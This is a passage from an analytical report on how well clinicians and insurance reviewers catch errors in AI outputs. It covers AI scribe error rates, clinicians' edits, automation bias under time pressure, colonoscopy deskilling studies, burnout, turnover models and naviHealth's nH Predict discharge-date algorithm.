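|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
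| Invented content ("hallucination") | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real content from the visit, wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two thirds of the drafts raised no concerns. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician found at least one error that carried a risk of serious harm. One draft stated that a patient had diabetes when she did not. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would encounter about one such draft a day.

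The real error rate could be higher, because the physicians assessed drafts of their own visits. They typically did this about four hours after the visit, and could report an omission only if they remembered what the draft had left out. They could also miss errors in the assessment that they would overlook when signing a note. The physicians were volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to. Newer AI scribes may make fewer errors than this one did in 2024.

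### What clinicians edit and why

Clinicians make many substantive changes to AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved a test, procedure or lab order, 30.3% a symptom, 27.3% a medication and 25.9% a diagnosis. A passage could fall into several categories. Only 7.2% involved tone or the degree of certainty. In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

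These figures show that clinicians change more than the wording. But the study included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it doesn't measure how often they edit or how many errors they missed.

The same team then asked 30 clinicians, most of them frequent users of a scribe, why they make such changes. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports several kinds of factual error. Some drafts attributed one person's words or history to another, including one that recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Drafts also left out "pertinent negatives", the symptoms a patient has denied having, which help a later reader see what the doctor ruled out. Other errors involved recording suspected diagnoses as firm ones. One clinician complained that when she says "possibly this", the AI "writes it as if it’s definitive".

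Clinicians also make many edits for reasons other than accuracy. Of the 30 clinicians, 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, while 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidence requirements and 26 wanted the note to read more professionally or be quicker to review. One neurosurgeon needed the note to document earlier physical therapy clearly enough for an insurer to approve an operation. These numbers count people rather than edits, but they are another reason not to equate editing with checking. A physician could add three sentences for billing and still miss the error that put the spouse's transplant in the patient's history.

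An unedited note is just as hard to interpret, because it may simply have been correct. At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited and changed 9% of the words in the median note. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026), a commentary by an analyst at a medical billing company, cites these figures as evidence that physicians have begun to skim their notes. But about 68% of the assessed drafts had no notable errors, far more than the 14.9% of notes left unedited, so physicians apparently edited many notes that had no notable errors.

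If physicians left notes unedited regardless of quality, 5.3% of the unedited notes would contain a serious error. That is 0.8% of all notes, or about 60 of the 7,545 in the pilot. If physicians left only correct notes unedited, the number would be zero. The true number could be anywhere in between, or above 60 if the least careful physicians happened to get the worst drafts. Finding it would require matching errors with edits in the same notes, which Taylor and colleagues say they are working on. Serious errors could also remain in notes that physicians did edit.

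Physicians also differ greatly in how much they edit. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. Physicians changed 34% of the words in the typical otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) note, compared with 8% in family practice, though both specialties rated the drafts highly. A specialist may need to rewrite a sound but generic draft. A hospital that used one threshold for the share of words changed to spot careless reviewers would therefore mostly be measuring specialty and style.

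### Whether checking fades with use

The data from UC Davis and UC Irvine can't settle whether clinicians check less as they get used to a scribe, which many people expect. The Davis pilot lasted two months, and Taylor and colleagues did not report whether editing changed during that time. The Irvine sample spans almost a year, but it excludes unedited notes, which should become more common if clinicians stop checking.

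Even a clear decline in editing would have several possible explanations. The vendor may have improved the software, or the hospital may have adjusted its templates. Clinicians also adapt to the scribe. A doctor who learns to say her findings aloud for the scribe will have fewer changes to make to her drafts, though she may be checking them as carefully as ever.

Clinicians' accounts suggest that time matters at least as much as habit. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) analyzed 162 discussions from 2023 to 2025 on Reddit medical forums. Contributors linked problems with AI scribes to time pressure, billing demands and poor integration with the record system, as well as to how individuals checked their notes. The study could not verify who the contributors were or whether the errors happened, and people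 with unusually good or bad experiences are more likely to post. But if these accounts are right, the same physician could check notes less well on busy days.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests that an obvious failure may make people more careful, and that one success may be enough to undo the effect. Besides the silent defects, each participant met two obvious failures, in which the tests failed and a comment explained why. When a silent defect came immediately after an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When a single correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The researchers treat this result as suggestive because the second figure comes from just six people and the tasks varied widely in difficulty.

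The same experiment contains evidence that people can improve. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second three. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice, rather than feedback, may explain some of the improvement. Clinicians seldom get comparable feedback, because a doctor who signs a wrong note may never hear about it.

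All of this happened within one session, on tasks that some participants considered unimportant. Over a year of using an AI scribe, clinicians could become more complacent, but they could also learn which mistakes it tends to make.

### When edits make things worse

Reviewers can also replace a correct AI output with a wrong one, and this becomes more likely as AI gets better. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* using g-AMIE, an experimental Google system. It interviews a patient by text without giving medical advice, then writes a message to the patient and a note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. A physician later reviews and edits both and decides whether to send the message.

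The researchers used 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews and wrote the same documents as the AI. Twenty primary care physicians with more experience reviewed the work without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Independent physicians then rated the diagnoses from before and after the reviewers' edits.

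Edits to g-AMIE's output improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. Edits to the human clinicians' work improved the diagnoses more often, in 12 cases for the early-career physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This is probably partly because g-AMIE left less room for improvement. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

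Reviewers did better with factual errors. g-AMIE sometimes misstated what the patient had told it, about as often as the human clinicians did, and in the study's qualitative analysis, reviewers consistently corrected these mistakes. The full transcript was on the screen next to the note, so they could compare the two. Judging a diagnosis is harder because no document contains the right answer. One possible reading of these results is that physicians are more useful for checking facts against a source than for second-guessing a diagnosis from a strong AI system.

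There are several reasons not to conclude that physicians should stop reviewing such systems' work. The reviewers used an unfamiliar interface and had limited ways to follow up with the patient. Many of their edits shortened the notes, such as by cutting the AI's explanation of its diagnosis, and a rater might mark down the shorter version even if the diagnosis was the same. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers and raters may have had different purposes in mind, such as billing or clear communication with the patient. Most of the researchers also work for Google, which has an interest in showing that its system performs well. Finally, the 60 simulated cases may have included few of the rare, dangerous errors that hospitals most want a human reviewer to catch.

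### Fewer errors with worse checking

As an illustration, suppose a clinic handles 1,000 drafts a month. At first the AI is wrong in 5% of them and staff catch 70% of the errors. A better model then cuts the error rate to 1%, but staff become less attentive and catch only 30%.

| | Earlier AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 35 | 3 |
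| Errors that get through | 15 | 7 |
| Drafts reviewed for each error caught | 29 | 333 |

The number of errors that get through falls from 15 to 7, so patients are safer even though staff now catch only 30% of errors instead of 70%. If staff had still caught 70%, only 3 errors would have got through, but they would have had to stay alert through about 143 drafts for each error they caught, up from 29. At one minute per draft, that is more than two hours of reading per error. At the 30% detection rate, it is about five and a half hours.

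However, the remaining 7 errors could do more damage than the original 15 if the better model no longer misspells drug names but still misses ketoacidosis.

The table also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce into correct drafts. With the earlier AI, staff catch 35 errors, so reviewing reduces total errors as long as they spoil fewer than 35 of the 950 correct drafts, or 3.7%. With the better AI, they catch only 3, so they must spoil fewer than 3 of 990, or 0.3%. A reviewer who was clearly useful with the earlier AI could therefore add more errors than they catch with the better one, even if they spoil correct drafts at the same rate.

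The clinic would also be more vulnerable if the AI got worse again, perhaps after a software update or because the clinic began to serve patients whose cases the model handles poorly. If the error rate returned to 5% while staff still caught only 30% of errors, 35 errors would get through each month, more than twice as many as before the better model arrived. Staff might check more carefully once they noticed the change, but they would have to catch some of the errors to notice it.

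## How skill loss, exhaustion and staff turnover affect checking

Clinicians could catch fewer AI errors if they lose skills through disuse, if they are exhausted, or if experienced colleagues leave and newcomers do the checking. Researchers have measured parts of each pathway, but the effect on the share of AI errors that clinicians catch is mostly inferred. After their clinics started using AI, doctors in Poland found fewer bowel growths when working without it, but a Norwegian trial found no such decline. Burned-out physicians report more medical errors, and people under time pressure rely more on AI advice.

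### Losing a skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor can notice that the AI has missed an adenoma only by finding it herself, so her detection rate without AI gives some indication of how well she could catch adenomas the AI misses.

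Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The centers were in a trial that used AI only on some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared those colonoscopies with ones done in the three months before the centers introduced AI. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

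Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (11% to 47%). The researchers had assumed that experienced clinicians would be less affected, according to The Hospitalist.

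The doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI are less focused and less motivated when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which physicians became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. To rule out changes unrelated to AI, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. But this argument makes a true loss of skill less likely too.

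The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, soon after the centers introduced AI. This let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The decline was largest at the two centers with the highest starting rates, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

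The results on days with AI give another reason for doubt. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In a separate trial, the same device raised detection by a relative 20% or so, so we would expect a rate of about 34% with AI if neither the patients nor the doctors had changed. The shortfall could be explained by the later patients having fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

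It is also unclear how much harm the decline would do. Doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy, so the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that a substantial change could have failed to show up in the study.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting decline in polyp detection in Norway. Thirteen doctors did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimeters or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7%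 lower after AI than before, but the interval ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. The results of the two studies are therefore compatible if the true decline is between 11% and 24%.

Both studies could also be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once people no longer use AI. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, so the trial would have missed a decline in finding those. The Polish situation is closer to that of clinicians who check AI output, since those clinicians work with AI all the time.

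Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors started using it, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but three years of practice could have hidden some loss. There is even less evidence beyond colonoscopy. The literature search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that the studies it covered rarely mentioned deskilling and did not systematically test for it over time.

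### Never acquiring the skill

A trainee who has always worked with AI may never learn to work without it. This is harder to measure than skill loss, because the trainee has no earlier unaided performance to compare against.

In the Norwegian trial, AI helped seven less experienced doctors find polyps in more colonoscopies while they used it, but there is no clear sign that they learned from it. The doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies each. They found polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped. The last figure is misleadingly high, because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in that phase. When the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were only 3% higher than at the start (from 21% lower to 34% higher).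 This estimate does not adjust for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which tend to raise the rate.

About 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, so we might have expected the doctors to improve anyway. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may have had little left to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after their first 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group that trained without AI could have separated these explanations. All seven doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they first used AI, so the trial also can't show what happens to people who train with it from their first day.

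Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that pathologists who leave routine bone marrow slides to AI may lose the visual practice they need to recognize its mistakes. This is an argument rather than a finding. It would apply even more strongly to trainees who never had the practice. A resident who has always had an AI scribe, for example, might not know what a good note contains and so overlook omissions in a draft. An experienced doctor might recover an old habit by occasionally working without AI, but a trainee would have to learn the skill first.

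### Burnout and medical error

In *Physician Burnout, Well-being, and Work Unit Safety Grades*, Tawfik, Profit and colleagues (2018) analyzed a 2014 survey of 6,586 US physicians. In the survey, 10.5% were concerned that they had made a major medical error in the previous three months. The share was 15% among physicians with symptoms of burnout and 5% among the rest. After adjustment for fatigue, specialty, working hours and the safety of the workplace, burned-out physicians had 2.22 times the odds of reporting an error (confidence interval 1.79 to 2.76). Excessive fatigue was separately associated with 38% higher odds (15% to 65%).

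The workplace seemed to matter at least as much as burnout. According to Stanford Medicine's summary, *Stanford study shows role of physician burnout in medical errors* (2018), physicians who gave their unit a low safety grade had three to four times the odds of reporting an error. A hospital that reduces exhaustion without making unsafe units safer may therefore prevent few errors.

Most other studies also link burnout to errors. *Healthcare Staff Wellbeing, Burnout, and Patient Safety*, a systematic review, covers 30 studies of burnout, of which 21 linked it to more errors, 4 found a partial link and 5 found none. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies and 20,643 physicians, in which burned-out physicians had 2.72 times the odds of reporting an error (2.19 to 3.37).

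But physicians' reports of their own errors are a poor basis for judging how much burnout contributes to errors. Tawfik and colleagues asked whether physicians were "concerned" that they had made an error, and an exhausted doctor may judge the same decision more harshly than a rested one would. A cynical doctor may worry less and report fewer errors than she makes. Tawfik and colleagues reply that self-reported errors correlate well with recorded ones. However, they also cite a study of intensive care staff that linked errors to depression but not to burnout.

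Errors can also cause burnout, since a doctor who has harmed a patient may become exhausted or withdraw from work. Tawfik and colleagues cite two studies that followed medical residents over time. Residents who reported errors were more likely to burn out later, and residents with burnout were more likely to report errors later. This helps to establish which came first, but the residents were still reporting their own errors. *Hope Modified the Association between Distress and Incidence of Self-Perceived Medical Errors* followed 836 physicians and found that the link between distress and errors depended on how hopeful they were. Hope might affect how many errors they made, or only how many they believed they had made.

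None of this evidence measures how well exhausted clinicians check AI output. The 2014 survey predates the AI tools discussed here, and the physicians mostly described errors of judgment, wrong diagnoses and technical mistakes during procedures. Someone too tired to diagnose well is plausibly also too tired to read a draft carefully, but exhaustion could affect checking more or less than it affects diagnosis.

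Even if exhaustion impairs checking, making clinicians less exhausted with AI scribes would improve checking only slightly. Suppose burned-out clinicians catch 50% of errors and others catch 60%. If burnout fell by 13 percentage points, as in Olson and colleagues' surveys, the average detection rate would rise by 1.3 points.

### Time pressure and reliance on AI

Experiments on time pressure come closer to measuring checking. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold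 for one type of genetic test.

In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI (7%), an expert changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. In another 29, the AI led an expert to change a wrong answer to a right one. The harmful changes were no more common under time pressure (19 with the countdown and 19 without), but they were more severe. The experts' answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without.

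Across all the images, the experts also followed the AI more closely under time pressure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55. This had some benefit because the AI was often right. With the countdown, the experts' average error was 12.2 points with AI and 15.3 without it.

The 7% figure can overstate how well the experts checked the AI's estimates. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of its wrong estimates. But such estimates vary, and some experts might have changed their answer on a second look even without AI. There were too few harmful changes to rule out a moderate effect of time pressure on how often they happen.

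*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, an experiment outside medicine, found a similar pattern. Participants relied more on a facial recognition system when they had less time, but they did not accept significantly more of its errors. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 44% under high time pressure and by 31% under low time pressure. But the system made only two errors in each condition, so the difference could be due to chance.

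Time pressure may reduce accuracy more when a clinician has to look something up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions and then tried again with a search system for medical literature. Under high time pressure, they got 41.0% right on the second attempt, compared with 64.7% under low time pressure. A doctor who doubts a dose in an AI draft also has to search for the right one and understand what she finds, though the experiment did not involve AI drafts.

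A countdown only roughly reproduces the time pressure of a busy clinic. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of specimens they must examine, not from a clock on each image. Fatigue may also affect checking differently from haste, since a tired clinician can lose concentration even with plenty of time.

### What leaves with experienced staff

Texas A&M University's *Why your doctors keep leaving* covers interviews with 17 leaders of four health systems in the Dallas-Fort Worth area. Keegan Warren, one of the researchers, said that organizations lose "years of institutional knowledge, mentoring relationships and practical experience" when a veteran clinician leaves. Each of these losses could make the checking of AI outputs worse, though the study did not measure checking.

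A nurse who has known a patient for years may realize at once that a draft has the wrong medication history, while a newcomer would have to search the chart. Experienced users also learn which errors a tool tends to make, such as an AI scribe recording a suspected diagnosis as a firm one. They can teach new colleagues what to look for if they stay long enough. This knowledge can become outdated, however, because the vendor can change the software at any time.

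Experiments give mixed evidence on whether experience makes people better at resisting wrong advice. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography study did best, although AI still often misled them. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested physicians and medical students on ear infections. It measured automation bias with an index, where values above 1 mean the AI misled people. The index fell from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years of experience. The experienced physicians were also less likely to hold on to a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, so they were not simply ignoring the AI.

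*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the pathology experiment further and found that participants relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or were more confident in their own estimates before seeing the AI's. But in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians with more years of experience agreed with the AI more often. That study had only ten participants, so it is weak evidence against the other studies.

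All these studies compare people by their experience in the profession, but turnover changes how long staff have worked in a particular place. A doctor who joins a hospital after 20 years elsewhere knows a lot of medicine but is new to the hospital's patients and perhaps its software. So we can't use these studies to estimate how much worse newcomers check AI outputs, or how long they take to catch up.

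### A model of turnover and missed errors

A simple model can still show how much turnover might matter. Suppose a share q of the staff leaves each year, the hospital replaces everyone who leaves, and a newcomer needs T years to learn to check well. If everyone is equally likely to leave, then:

**share of newcomers = 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ**

With 10% turnover, 90% of staff stay through the first year and 90% of those stay through the second. After two years, 81% of the original staff remain and 19% are newcomers. The miss rate, the share of AI errors that nobody catches, is then:

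**miss rate = 1 − (share of newcomers × their detection rate + share of experienced staff × their detection rate)**

The table assumes that newcomers catch 50% of errors and need two years to reach the level of experienced staff. The last column shows how many wrong drafts staff would miss each month in a clinic that has 70 of them. All the detection rates are illustrative.

| Yearly turnover | Share of newcomers | Detection rate of experienced staff | Miss rate | Errors that get through |
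|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 70% | 34% | 24 |
| 25% | 44% | 70% | 39% | 27 |
| 10% | 19% | 60% | 42% | 29 |

Checking at a hospital can get worse even if few staff leave. Raising turnover from 10% to 25% increases the miss rate by about five percentage points. If turnover stays at 10% but experienced staff become less careful and catch only 60% of errors instead of 70%, the miss rate rises by about eight points. If they caught 64%, the miss rate would rise as much as it does with the higher turnover.

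This also limits how much AI scribes could improve checking by improving retention. If a scribe reduced turnover from 7% to 6.3%, in line with the earlier estimate based on Stanford's departures and the fall in burnout, the miss rate would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point. That gain would disappear if experienced staff's detection rate fell by 0.3 percentage points, which could easily happen if they trusted the scribe a little too much.

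Assuming that everyone is equally likely to leave probably overstates the harm from turnover somewhat. In the earlier turnover study, the hospital nurses who left had been licensed for a median of only one year. If newcomers leave more often, many of the people who leave each year had not yet learned to check well. For example, if overall turnover were 25% and half of all newcomers left in their first year, newcomers would make up 37.5% of staff instead of 44%, and the miss rate would be 37.5% instead of 39%.

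The model depends most on the assumption that newcomers check less well. Someone new to a tool may read its drafts with more suspicion than a colleague who has seen many good ones. If newcomers caught 70% of errors and experienced staff only 60%, raising turnover from 10% to 25% would reduce the miss rate from 38% to 36%. A hospital would have to compare what share of errors its new and long-serving staff catch, because turnover figures alone don't show which group checks better.

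## Utilization review: nurses and doctors who check coverage decisions

A reviewer at an insurance company may notice that software is wrong about a patient and still not overrule it. In the best-documented case, former staff of UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth say managers pressed them to end nursing home stays on the date an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides coverage, and a lawsuit over its use is still undecided. Hospitals also employ reviewers, largely to contest insurers' denials. In 2026, Montefiore in New York laid off 12 of them after introducing new software. Nearly all the evidence on these cases comes from journalists, court filings and a union.

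### From request to appeal

When patients are too ill to manage at home after leaving the hospital, their doctors may ask the insurer to pay for a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. For many Medicare Advantage plans, naviHealth reviews these requests before the patient moves in and reviews during the stay whether the plan should keep paying.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, can approve care but can't deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that the care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's records and can deny coverage. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

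The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints four 2023 articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed current and former staff. Ross and Herman report that coordinators ran an algorithm called nH Predict when a patient arrived at the facility. It estimated how long the patient would stay, and coordinators then timed their reviews around the predicted discharge date.

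If naviHealth stops payment, the patient can appeal to an outside contractor that settles such disputes for Medicare, and a patient who keeps losing can eventually go before a judge. Several people can overrule the software, but each may face consequences for doing so. The table draws on the accounts that Ross and Herman collected.

| Person | How they can overrule the software | What it may cost them |
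|---|---|---|
| Care coordinator | Approve more days or recommend them to a physician | Questions from managers, retraining, a missed performance target |
| Medical director | Approve more days | Time to read the file; any penalty is unknown |
| Treating doctor or nursing home | Send more evidence or argue the case by phone | Unpaid staff time |
| Patient or family | Appeal | Nursing home bills if the appeal fails |

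Formally, a coordinator can approve coverage alone, but a denial takes two people. This favors the patient only if coordinators feel free to approve. Former coordinators told Ross and Herman that most of their requests to extend a stay failed, which suggests that in practice they needed someone else's agreement.

The medical directors' workload is also uncertain. About 1,500 of the coordinators handle patients already in a facility, and one coordinator told STAT about having 27 patients at a time. If that were typical and stays lasted 17 days, about 2,400 patients would reach their predicted date each day. If half of those cases went to a physician, each medical director would have about ten a day, in addition to requests for new admissions. Ten cases a day could be manageable if the files were short, but a former medical director at another review company said a file may run to 300 pages.

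### How nH Predict estimates a stay

The coordinator enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions about daily life, such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet. nH Predict compares the answers and the patient's age and living situation with a database of about 6 million earlier patients. It then produces a report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

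An estimate based on similar patients can help a family plan, and several former employees told Ross and Herman they found it useful. But even an accurate average is too short for many patients. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, pointed out that patients sicker than average could lose coverage too early, and that nobody can know at admission what will happen later.

The length of past stays is also a poor guide to how much care patients need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, noted that people leave nursing homes for reasons other than recovery, including running out of money or coverage. If earlier patients left too soon because insurers stopped paying, an algorithm trained on their stays would predict equally short stays for new patients. naviHealth has not published a study of the algorithm's accuracy, and Ross and Herman could not find out exactly which patients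 are in the database.

The case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, shows how an estimate can become part of a physician's decision. nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and two days later her insurer, a naviHealth client, issued the denial. At the time, she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

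Walter's stay was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and one case can't show how often this happened. But the case is hard to reconcile with naviHealth's statement that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, unless the physician would have reached the same decision without the estimate.

### The 1% target

According to the internal documents, naviHealth gave coordinators a goal in 2022 of keeping patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's estimate. In 2023, it narrowed the goal to less than 1%. The company added up the days across patients, so if the algorithm gave ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay no more than 101.

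This leaves very little room for a patient who recovers slowly. If one of the ten needs eight extra days, the coordinator can meet the target only if the other nine leave a total of seven days early. Some of them may be ready, but the coordinator has a reason to hurry all of them.

The target is also so narrow that an individual coordinator could easily miss it by chance. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, and the coordinator always lets patients stay exactly as long as they need. If individual stays vary around the estimate following a bell curve, then:

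**chance of missing the target = P(Z > t × L × √n ÷ s)**

Here t is the permitted excess, L the average estimate in days, n the number of patients, s the standard deviation of the difference between actual and estimated stays, and Z a standard normal variable. The table uses an average estimate of 17 days and a standard deviation of 6 days, both chosen for illustration.

| Patients counted | Chance of missing a 3% target | Chance of missing a 1% target |
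|---|---|---|
| 50 (about a month's work for one coordinator) | 27% | 42% |
| 10,000 (a large part of the company) | practically zero | 0.2% |

A 1% target therefore makes some sense as a check on the whole company, but one person's result in one month mostly reflects luck. A spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures of performance, and did not apply to the care of any individual patient. If coordinators missed it, supervisors would look more closely at why.

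The documents only partly fit this description. One lists the 1% figure among a case manager's own performance goals for 2023, and a staff presentation showed how case managers did against it each month. But the same presentation gives some evidence that they were not simply following the algorithm. They met the target early in the year but went over it in the summer, so some patients must have stayed longer than predicted.

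### Pressure, discipline and dissent

Former employees said the company became much stricter after UnitedHealth's Optum division bought it in May 2020. Managers questioned coordinators who tried to extend stays beyond the predicted date, and suggested retraining for those who did so repeatedly. According to one training document, if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, coordinators were to say that the estimate already accounted for the severity of the patient's condition and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence that could justify a longer stay.

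Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload, so it isn't clear that she would have kept her job if she had met that target. Ross and Herman report her account and those of two other former case managers, who also said that missing the target could lead to discipline. UnitedHealth replied that it considers a wide variety of factors when it reviews employees and does not reward staff for using a tool to deny care.

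Staff also disagreed with the physicians above them. In 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained that naviHealth had stopped paying for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. The coordinators had recommended longer stays. A supervisor told them that one physician who had repeatedly overturned such recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read all the documents in a case.

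These accounts describe a different problem from automation bias. The coordinators noticed that the date was wrong for a patient, and had evidence for it, but could not get it changed. For reviewers in this position, the detection rate depends on two things:

**detection rate = share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors corrected**

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 predicted dates are too early. If coordinators notice 80% of these errors and obtain more days in a quarter of the cases they notice, they correct 40, or 20% of the errors. If training helped them notice every error, they would correct 50. If they still noticed 80% but their managers and the physicians accepted three quarters of their objections, they would correct 120. Better training in spotting AI errors would therefore do little for patients in a workplace like the one the former staff describe.

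The pressure continued after patients won their appeals. A former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records immediately so that the company could start another review. She said another denial nearly always followed. Gloria Bent won two appeals over her husband's stay after brain surgery, but lost the third a few days later. He went home with a fever, and the hospital then treated him for bacterial meningitis for three weeks. The company said it may issue repeated denials because an obstacle to discharge no longer exists, or because it disagrees with the contractor that decided the appeal.

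Managers also tracked how many of each coordinator's patients appealed. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her number was too high and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. The company says it asks why patients appeal so it can resolve their problems. But if appeals count against a coordinator, she has a reason to discourage them, and they are patients' main protection against a wrong decision.

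naviHealth also placed restrictions on reviewers that did not depend on nH Predict. Until November 2023, it did not let coordinators approve skilled nursing care for most patients who already lived in a nursing home, or for some with dementia or wounds. Coordinators had to send these requests to physicians, who usually denied them, according to one current and one former employee. The company said the cases were complex enough to need a physician, and that it did not know its denial rates. It said it lifted the restrictions because of an internal review, though it did so shortly before federal audits began. The current employee, who said the company had "tied our hands so tight", questioned why it was suddenly giving coordinators the freedom to approve care.

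### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

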